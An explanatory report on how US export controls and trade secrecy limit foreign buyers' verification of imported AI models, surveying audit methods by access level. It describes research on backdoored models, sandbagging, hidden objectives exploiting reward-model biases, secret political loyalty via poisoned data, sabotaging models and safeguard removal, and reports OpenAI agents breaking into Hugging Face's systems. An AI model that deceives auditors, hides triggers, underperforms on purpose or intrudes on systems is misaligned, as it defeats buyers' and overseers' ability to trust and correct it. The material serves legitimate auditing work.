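# Export Controls Versus a Buyer's Ability to Verify Imported AI Systems

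## The buyer's problem and the rules that stand in its way

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. Governments have long applied them to weapons, machines and blueprints, and the United States now applies them to artificial intelligence as well. This affects nearly every other government, because nearly all of them import their most capable AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the US and China hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the leading models, and that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

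A government that imports an AI system has to answer for what the system does, so it needs assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as required in its intended use. Much of the best evidence lies inside the system and in the developer's records of building and testing it. The exporting state may forbid the developer to show this material to foreigners, and the developer may prefer to keep it private anyway. A buyer can therefore end up with a system that it may use but not examine. The buyer can also lose access to the system. In June 2026, a US order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, a step that the law firm note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) called unprecedented.

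### What there is to examine

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are right often enough, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Having the weights is far from understanding them, because nobody can read through them and find the rule a model uses to tell a tank from a tractor.

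Source code is the human-readable text that people write to train the model, run it, and filter its inputs and outputs. Training data are the examples from which the model learned. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that developers build their goals into a data set when they select and label the data. Training data can therefore show a buyer what the developer was aiming at, and Brockmann suggests that export officials can use them in the same way. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job by changing its weights.

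A customer does not have to receive any of this. Many developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives an answer.

### Two buyers

Two invented cases will serve throughout.

Example A is a ministry in a country allied to the United States. It uses a US general-purpose model through an API to summarise case files and look for security flaws in government software. The ministry holds no part of the model and sees only what it sends and what it gets back.

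In Example B, an allied army buys a drone with an imported target-recognition model made by a US company. The model runs on the drone's own computer because an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes how Ukraine, for this reason, uses drones that carry out part of an attack autonomously. The army physically has the model's weights, though perhaps in a locked or encrypted form that its engineers cannot open.

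Both buyers must establish that the system performs well in their own conditions, that it has no hidden behaviour, that the version delivered is the version tested, that it still behaves as intended after an update, and that it will remain available.

**Performance in the buyer's own conditions.** The ministry needs to know how often the model misreads a case file in the national language, under national law. The army needs error rates for its own terrain and weather, and for the vehicles and camouflage it expects to meet. A supplier's figures may come from different conditions. As Goussac and Boulanin explain, an aircraft or a missile gives predictable outputs for given inputs, and engineers have had decades to refine the tests. Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is hard to apply to machine learning, so testers rely on simulation and field trials, which only partly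 show how a system might fail. When a system does fail, the model's opacity makes the cause hard to find.

**Absence of hidden behaviour.** Someone who tampers with a model or its training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. For example, the drone's model might ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on the roof, or the ministry's model might overlook security flaws in one supplier's code. Ordinary performance tests would not reveal the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns of such backdoors in guidance on AI supply chains, and adds that attackers can hide malicious software among the weights. Agencies from seven other countries endorsed the guidance, including the US National Security Agency, so the US has backed advice to check imported models even though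 its own export rules can obstruct those checks.

If the army can read the delivered model file, it can compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anything in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the version its testers approved. This detects tampering during delivery, but not changes made before the supplier published the hash.

The ministry has no file to fingerprint. It could try to recognise the model from its answers, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found this unreliable. The researchers trained classifiers to tell four open models from compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory and money. With 10,000 text samples from each version, accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart about 98 per cent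 of the time in earlier work. Asking a model what it was also helped little, because it might name its family and developer but seldom gave its size or compression correctly. A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Later methods also produce false positives. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several current tests compare the service with a single reference set-up of the claimed model, so an honest provider who changes the set-up appears to be cheating. The ministry is worse off than most auditors because it cannot run a reference copy of a closed model.

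**Behaviour after updates.** The Australian guidance tells organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and to test each new version before they use it. This is sound advice but hard to follow. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps changing the product, usually through the cloud, while procurement rules still assume a finished product that can be certified once. The ministry may not control when the changes arrive. The army could refuse updates, but Goussac and Boulanin also report that in Ukraine an opponent's countermeasures can cancel an AI advantage within months. If retesting is slow, the army has to choose between an outdated model and an untested one.

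No test of the model can show whether it will remain available, because that depends on what a foreign company and a foreign government do later. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June 2026 government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The ministry in Example A could lose its system in the same way. The army's drones would keep flying, but without new training for new targets they would become steadily less effective. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (2026), Irma Arguello treats dependence on imported systems as a risk for states to examine before they sign a military AI contract.

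### Export law

Three barriers keep these buyers from getting the evidence they need: export law, trade secrecy, and the buyers' own lack of skill or computing power. These barriers are worth considering separately because removing one does not affect the others.

Export law can restrict what a seller shares, even when the seller is willing. Governments keep control lists that describe items by their technical characteristics, and a company may need an export licence, which is government permission for a particular transfer, to export a listed item. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls defence articles, which are items on the US list of military goods, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ministry's general-purpose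 model is a dual-use item, if the rules cover it at all. The army's target-recognition model is probably a defence article if the developer designed it for a weapon. Governments can also use catch-all controls to restrict unlisted items because of who will use them and for what.

These rules cover knowledge as well as objects, and this is what matters most for a buyer that wants to inspect a system. Brockmann explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates its control lists, defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This includes technical assistance and technical data, and on Brockmann's reading the data could include algorithms, training data and trained models. In Example B, a set of labelled test images for the army might therefore need a licence, as might an afternoon of help from one of the supplier's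 engineers.

Controls on technology apply only to information "required" for the controlled performance of a listed item, and information in the public domain is generally exempt. But Brockmann finds that many states are unclear about how the standards apply to AI, and that exporters struggle to work out whether the rules cover them. A seller who is unsure, and who faces penalties for guessing wrong, has good reason to disclose less than the law allows.

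The exporting state wants to prevent diversion, in which a sensitive item passes to someone it never approved. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, explains that an adversary who obtains a model's weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Fine-tuning can strip out the developer's safeguards. *Geopolitical Considerations*, published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also raised the concern that widely available weights would undercut US controls on chips by giving rival states the product of computing power they could not buy. Diversion can happen without bad faith by the ally, since a thief can copy weights from an allied ministry's server as well as from the developer. The exporting state therefore has to judge its ally's computer security as well as its intentions.

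### Trade secrecy

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A seller can waive trade secret protection, but it cannot waive an export control. Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and others attack the safeguards of its Fable 5 model to find weaknesses in the weeks before launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The foreign officials had access because the company wanted them to have it. An export licence alone would not have been enough, because it permits disclosure but does not require it.

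A seller may give one tester access that it refuses another. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the European Union's AI Office because it is also a regulator. Hurel adds that nobody has agreed what "sufficient" access for an outside tester would be, which leaves each buyer to bargain alone. Sellers also withdraw access they once gave. Some APIs used to reveal much about the probabilities a model gave to each possible next word, which are a far better clue to the model's identity than its text alone. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted the feature that made it possible to reconstruct the full set of probabilities after researchers showed how to do so.

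Sellers have an investment to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Competitors may not need the weights to profit from that spending, because they can train a cheaper model on the expensive one's answers, a technique known as distillation. US officials accused Moonshot of doing this to Fable 5 when it built Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and a second article in Just Security called the accusation technically weak because the dates hardly fit. Still, the possibility of distillation gives developers a commercial reason to be wary of customers who send very large numbers of probing questions, as a buyer testing a model thoroughly would.

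### The buyer's own limits

Even with an export licence and a seller who agrees to everything, the buyer still needs people who can test a model and machines that can run it. SIPRI lists the shortage of AI-literate personnel among the main difficulties for military buyers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites figures showing that roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance is located in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Data centres in most other countries lack the chips for advanced use, let alone training, so a ministry there could receive the full weights of a leading model and have nowhere to run them.

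Spending money can lower this barrier, but not the one set by export law. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to evaluate models, including staff training, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with billions for building leading models at home. Britain has started on the military side. In November 2025 its defence ministry launched a pilot "AI Model Arena" with the company Advai to measure models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

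Buyers have reason to spend money on verification because they remain responsible for how the system is used. If the ministry acts on a bad summary, the citizen's complaint goes to the ministry. If the drone strikes a school bus, the army that launched it has to account for the strike. Many states also have a treaty duty to review the legality of a new weapon before they use it. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states cannot simply accept a supplier's word on reliability, fairness or predictability, and that demanding assurances is different from verifying them. In their view, a state can get independent testing from its own experts, trusted outside evaluators, or both. For a foreign buyer, either kind of expert may need a US licence and the seller's consent before looking inside the model.

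## What a buyer can learn from each level of access

In early 2024, outside testers of the leading AI models mostly had black-box access, which let them send inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. White-box access also lets a tester inspect and change the model's weights and internal computations. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each word. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

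Some have disputed that testers need more than queries. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum and argued that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations still rely on black-box access.

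A foreign buyer who wants more than query access has to ask for things that export officials control and sellers keep secret, so it helps to know what each further level of access would add.

### Ordinary queries

The ministry in Example A can begin with the access it already pays for. It can take a thousand old case files in the national language, have its own staff write correct summaries, and count the model's mistakes. The army can run a similar test with labelled pictures of its own terrain, provided it can feed pictures to the drone's model on the ground. These tests give the most direct evidence of how a system performs in the buyer's own conditions.

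The number of queries depends on how rare a failure the buyer has to rule out. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95 per cent confidence, the tester sets this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

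When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the army tolerates only 1 failure in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one trial fails.

The ministry might manage 300,000 queries, but it would need a way to mark the answers, and a seller worried about distillation may object to so many queries. The army cannot fly 300,000 test missions, so it will use recorded or simulated images. Three hundred thousand video frames from ten flights provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle in the same light.

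The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose 5 per cent of the scenes the drone encounters in the field contain snow, but the test set had none. The clean run provides no evidence about snowy scenes, so the true failure rate could be as high as 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times what the army tolerates.

Hidden triggers are a worse problem. In the backdoor from the previous section, the model ignores any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof. If one test image in a million happened to show the pattern, a set of 300,000 images would have about a 26 per cent chance of including it even once. An attacker would choose a rarer pattern and could then paint it on every vehicle. Running more tests of the same kind does not fix this, because the 3/n bound limits the average failure rate over inputs that the tester chose, and the attacker chooses the inputs in the field.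 Casper and colleagues note that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

Queries work better on small, narrow models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as treating an established risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each copy three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws, which made its descriptions of them only slightly more accurate.

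This result is encouraging for buyers of simple scoring systems, but the test conditions favoured the auditor. The models had only 25 inputs, the flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. Many of the problems the auditor reported were also false or trivial. Of those the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small. A target-recognition model takes in a whole image instead of 25 facts about a patient, so far more combinations of inputs could trigger a flaw.

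Queries can also help a buyer check whether its own test is reliable. If the ministry uses a public benchmark, a high score may only mean that the model saw the answers in training. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a way to check this from outputs alone. On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished datasets used in training from others with an average AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test set that the ministry writes itself avoids this problem, at least until the ministry first sends the questions to the provider.

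### Queries with the safeguards removed

A commercial model usually comes with filters that block certain requests and answers, and its training makes it refuse others. An ordinary customer tests the filters and the training together and cannot tell which one caused a refusal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer can offer without giving access to the model's internals: a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, a switch to turn off the filters, and the model's raw written reasoning.

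This level of access lets a tester tell whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because a safeguard stops it. The difference matters to the ministry because it uses the model to look for security flaws in government software, and a filter against hacking could block some of that work. If the filter causes a failure, performance may change whenever the seller adjusts the filter, even though the model stays the same. The tester can also see what an attacker could do with the model after getting round the safeguards.

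However, the tester is still guessing at inputs and so still can't find rare triggers. The version without safeguards also differs by design from the one the ministry will use, so the finished product has to be tested as well.

### Fine-tuning

At the next level of access, the buyer can fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on the buyer's own examples. A developer can offer this through an API while keeping the weights on its own computers. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access. A buyer negotiating for "grey-box access" should therefore specify the operations it wants.

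Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show when asked. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), with researchers from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

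In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single worked example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. However, the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

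A buyer who suspects it has received a weakened export version could use this method to find out what the model can really do. The buyer would have to know which ability to look for, since training on other tasks did not bring out the hidden performance. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, testers can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Casper and colleagues explain that gradients make searching for failures more efficient because an algorithm can move step by step towards an input that causes one. The army's engineers could use gradients to find out how small a change to a picture of a tank makes the model mistake it for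 a tractor.

How much a buyer gains from access to a model's internals depends on what the buyer wants to check. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained automatic auditors for three tasks and varied each auditor's access, query limit and size. One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. For this task, more queries helped much more than access to the internals, because the difference in treatment shows in the outputs. Another task was to catch a developer who reported the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had sent. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

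In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. They reached an average AUC of 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts, without seeing the models' hidden layers (the successive stages of computation). Seeing the single layer nearest the output raised this to 0.98, and deeper layers added almost nothing. This suggests a possible compromise for a seller reluctant to share a model's weights, who could reveal one layer's activity and keep the weights private.

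However, these auditors had learned from examples of the same kind of lie. On new kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. A buyer looking for hidden behaviour usually faces this harder task, because it has no examples of the fault. Some hidden behaviours can escape even a complete inspection of the weights, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes for one class of model.

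### Records

Charnock and colleagues divide a developer's useful records into four groups: training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own tests, and its safety measures. The developer can disclose each group in more or less detail. For training data, limited disclosure lists the topics and websites the developer left out, while thorough disclosure gives the make-up of the data set and lets the tester search it under supervision.

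Records help a buyer judge whether test results will hold in the field. The army could find out how many training pictures contained snow, or whether its own vehicles were labelled correctly, before it spent money on trials. The developer's failed tests would show which weaknesses to look for. A record of what changed in an update would help the ministry decide how much to retest. Records don't replace testing, because a developer can keep accurate records of a model that behaves badly.

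After an accident, a buyer may have only its own records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an organisation using someone else's model typically has the logs, the prompts and a trace of the model's actions, while the owner holds the weights, the training data and the history of how they were produced. The buyer could therefore reconstruct what happened but might never learn why.

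Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get only limited access to the developer's files. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

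How much evaluators can learn also depends on how long they have access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may still be changing the model, so the version that goes on sale may differ from the one evaluated.

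### Searches for planted flaws

Researchers can test whether extra access helps to find hidden behaviour by planting some and seeing who finds it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, training a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal that it did so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. According to Goyal and colleagues, that team was also limited to an API. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure alone cannot show which mattered more.

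AI agents later tried the same game with a full set of tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time. The agent often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The most useful tools were the ones for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data.

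AuditBench is a much larger trial, and its results are less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to when asked. Some were harmless, such as constant flattery. Another, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, might worry a foreign ministry. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58.0 per cent by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the black-box tool, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent by giving the investigator false leads.

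These results do not show that a customer's account is enough. The most successful tool bypassed the chat format, which ordinary chat services do not let users do. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often had useful evidence from the internals but failed to draw the right conclusion. A skilled human might do better. None of the tools searched the training data, which had mattered a lot in the 2025 game.

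Training data mattered again in an experiment on secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Five standard black-box techniques detected nothing, even when the auditor knew what those circumstances were. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

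Lamerton and Roger then had another AI model read 100 random samples from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. When one sample in eight was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated samples were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated samples was. These are small numbers, and a careful attacker might disguise the samples. Still, if a buyer worried about hidden loyalties can make only one request, these results suggest asking to search the training data rather than for the weights.

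Human readers can also catch what automated summaries miss. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which would sabotage the company's work. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours with the help of an automated auditor. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence got lost among roughly 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This was an easy case, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, but it suggests that a buyer should pay for people to read transcripts as well as for software to produce them.

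These percentages depend partly on how the researchers built their test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) rebuilt 80 published test models with a different training method. Where the new version kept more of the original model's general ability, one common tool for reading a model's internals tended to work better. So a buyer should not treat 58 per cent, or any other figure here, as the chance of catching a flaw in a commercial product.

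### Is this the model that was tested?

Test results apply to one version of a model, and a remote provider can switch to another, perhaps to save money or to make an improvement. Cai and colleagues found it hard to recognise a compressed copy from its answers, as the previous section described. Noticing that a service has changed since last week is easier, because the buyer can compare the service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

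*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models, where users might have expected stability. When the researchers asked about some of these changes, two companies said they could not share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly.

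That method needs word probabilities, which many services do not reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It finds inputs for which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers, then sends those inputs repeatedly. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The ministry could afford to run a check like this every day and retest whenever it flagged a change.

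An audit can flag a change without identifying what changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78 per cent of switches to a different underlying model, but only 8 per cent of small changes to the setting that controls how random the answers are. It also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model was doing more or less reasoning before it answered. The ministry might want to know about even an honest change of that kind, but it would not be grounds for accusing the provider of fraud.

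A dishonest provider could also substitute a cheaper model on a small share of requests. If it does so for 5 in every 100, the average across all answers barely changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the hard case. An auditor who has the weights can run a reference copy and calculate how likely it would be to produce each answer, while allowing for the provider's undocumented settings. The ministry has no such copy, but if the provider supports attestation, it could instead check a signed statement from the provider's hardware about the software it is running.

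Different companies may also offer a model under the same name. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between providers, and within a single provider over time, so the ministry's approval should name the provider and the date as well as the model. Unofficial resellers are riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", whose operators claim to pass requests on to official models, and found that their performance differed significantly from that of the official models. People use them partly because the official service is unavailable where they live, and a ministry that had just lost access through an export order might be tempted to do the same.

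The army can compare hashes instead, unless the supplier has locked the model file. In that case, the army has to rely on the supplier's assurances or on the hardware.

### What the weights leave out

A buyer with the complete weights can run as many tests as its computers allow without showing the questions to anyone, and no provider can change the model without its knowledge. But the buyer still does not know where the model came from. A hash identifies a file, but not who trained the model or later altered it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examined a way to detect whether someone had removed the refusals from a downloaded model by comparing it with the original. The check failed when the supposed original had also been altered. The buyer therefore needs a reference that the publisher has signed, or an equally trustworthy record of the model's history.

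The weights also don't reveal intent. If the drone's model overlooks one type of vehicle, the cause may be sabotage, a labelling mistake or too few pictures, and the weights could look much the same in each case. Training records and the developer's internal correspondence are more likely to show the cause.

A buyer with the weights still has only test results, not a proof of how the model will behave, and those results depend on the assumptions behind the 3/n bound. The rest of the system also needs testing. The ministry's results depend on its prompts and the documents the model can look up. The drone's results depend on its camera, the software that prepares the images, and the threshold at which a score becomes a decision to attack.

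## How US dual-use rules treat model weights, remote use and inspection

A foreign buyer can learn much from a model's weights, its training records and conversations with the developer's engineers that it cannot learn by querying the model. For a general-purpose model, whether a US developer may share these depends mostly on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. A lawyer advising the seller asks, in order, whether the item is subject to the EAR, how the control list classifies it, whether it needs a licence for the destination, user and use, and, if so, whether an exception applies.

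### Whether the rules apply at all

The EAR apply to nearly all goods, software and technology in the United States, and to items of US origin wherever they are. They also apply to some items made abroad, either because these contain more than a set share of controlled US content or because their makers relied on certain US technology. The second test is called the foreign direct product rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that the Bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software produced in Germany. Bosch had needed US licences to sell them because the plants depended on equipment derived from US technology and it knew that the end users were Huawei or its affiliates. In a separate case, Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, agreed to pay about $252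 million. Its staff had used a test from import law to decide that machines assembled in South Korea no longer counted as American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes from the EAR any item that certain other departments control exclusively, including defence articles under the ITAR. The army's target-recognition model in Example B is probably excluded for this reason. Published technology and software are also outside the EAR. "Published" means that the public can obtain the material and is free to pass it on, so the ministry in Example A needs no licence to read a developer's public safety report.

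For unpublished records, trade secrecy and export law reinforce each other. A developer will want a confidentiality agreement before it shows the ministry its test logs. Logs shared under such an agreement are not published, so they stay subject to the EAR. The developer could take them outside the rules by posting them online, but they would then no longer be secret.

### Classification

An item subject to the EAR either fits an entry on the Commerce Control List or falls into a residual class called EAR99. Each entry has a five-character code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An EAR99 item can go to most countries without a licence, unless the rules restrict the buyer or the intended use.

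Since 19 November 2026 the list has had no entry for model weights as such, so an exporter has to check whether they fit another entry. SIPRI explains that the usual test for software is whether it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. For technology, the test is whether it is "required". Brockmann expects basic learning algorithms not to meet that test in most cases because they have so many applications, even where the finished model would meet it. Arms makers often build their own data sets, which are easier to classify.

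The ministry's model is probably EAR99 under these tests, because a model that summarises documents and reads code is not required for the controlled performance of any particular machine. The security work needs a closer look because the list covers software specially designed to control or deliver intrusion tools, and technology used to develop such tools. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for this, but a version trained to find and exploit flaws would come closer to fitting these entries.

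The classification of weights is also unclear. The Bureau's 2025 rule on weights, described below, treated them as technology. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed. The classification matters because the rules on inspection cover revealing technology and source code, but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

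### Licences and exceptions

Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and a country chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. Other rules apply to particular users and uses regardless of the item's classification. The Bureau keeps a list of companies and institutions that need a licence to receive US items, and it restricts uses such as nuclear weapons and, in certain countries, military intelligence. Commerce can also require one company to get a licence by sending it an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

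If a licence is required, the seller looks for an exception. One exception covers agencies of listed friendly governments, which might help the ministry, but it excludes some sensitive items. Exceptions help much less with controls on users and uses, because most of those controls allow few or none.

### Inspection as an export

Under the EAR, letting a foreign government inspect an AI system can count as a release, even if no file changes hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* covers "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code subject to the rules. Oral and written exchanges count too, in the United States or abroad. If a ministry official reads the developer's training code on a screen in California and takes no notes, the developer has still released it.

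An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals controlled information. An official who walks through a data centre and sees rows of locked cabinets has probably not learned any "technology" in the legal sense. If an engineer opens a cabinet and explains how the machines fit together, the visit may become a release. The section also covers anyone who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or a decryption key. A developer could not avoid the rules by sending the ministry an encrypted file without a licence and then reading out the key over the telephone.

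A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) treated such a release as an export to the person's "home country or countries", with an exemption for lawful permanent residents of the US. Since the Bureau rewrote the definitions in 2016, the release has counted as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose the ministry sends three engineers to the developer's office, and one is a contractor with Chinese citizenship. The developer has to check what licence it would need to export the same technology to China, even though the contractor works for an allied government and will return to that ally's country. The ministry can avoid the problem by sending a different engineer, if it has one with the right skills.

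A release needs a licence only where an ordinary export of the same technology to the same country would. If the training code is EAR99, the ally's official can usually read it without a licence. The burden on verification therefore depends on how the technology is classified. For about two years, the hardest classification question concerned a rule that was never enforced.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

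In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control entry for model weights. It did so through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau focused on weights because a model's general design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. It argued that exporting the most advanced models to any foreign destination would raise the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls.

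The Bureau also saw drawbacks to keeping models in the United States. Foreign organisations might find beneficial uses that US companies would miss, and US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any user in any country, with exceptions. Officials would judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient accepted.

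The new entry, 4E091, covered closed weights from models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Open-weight models and smaller closed ones were outside it, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. To get a sense of the threshold, take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. With 100,000 such chips, a developer would need

10^26 / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

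or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months. Only developers with very large clusters would have reached the threshold quickly.

A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let organisations based in listed allied countries receive the weights without a licence. The list had 18 countries besides the United States, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Poland and Portugal were not on it, although both are US military allies. If the ministry in Example A had been in Warsaw, its supplier would have needed a US licence to install the weights there, whether the ministry wanted to use the model or only examine it.

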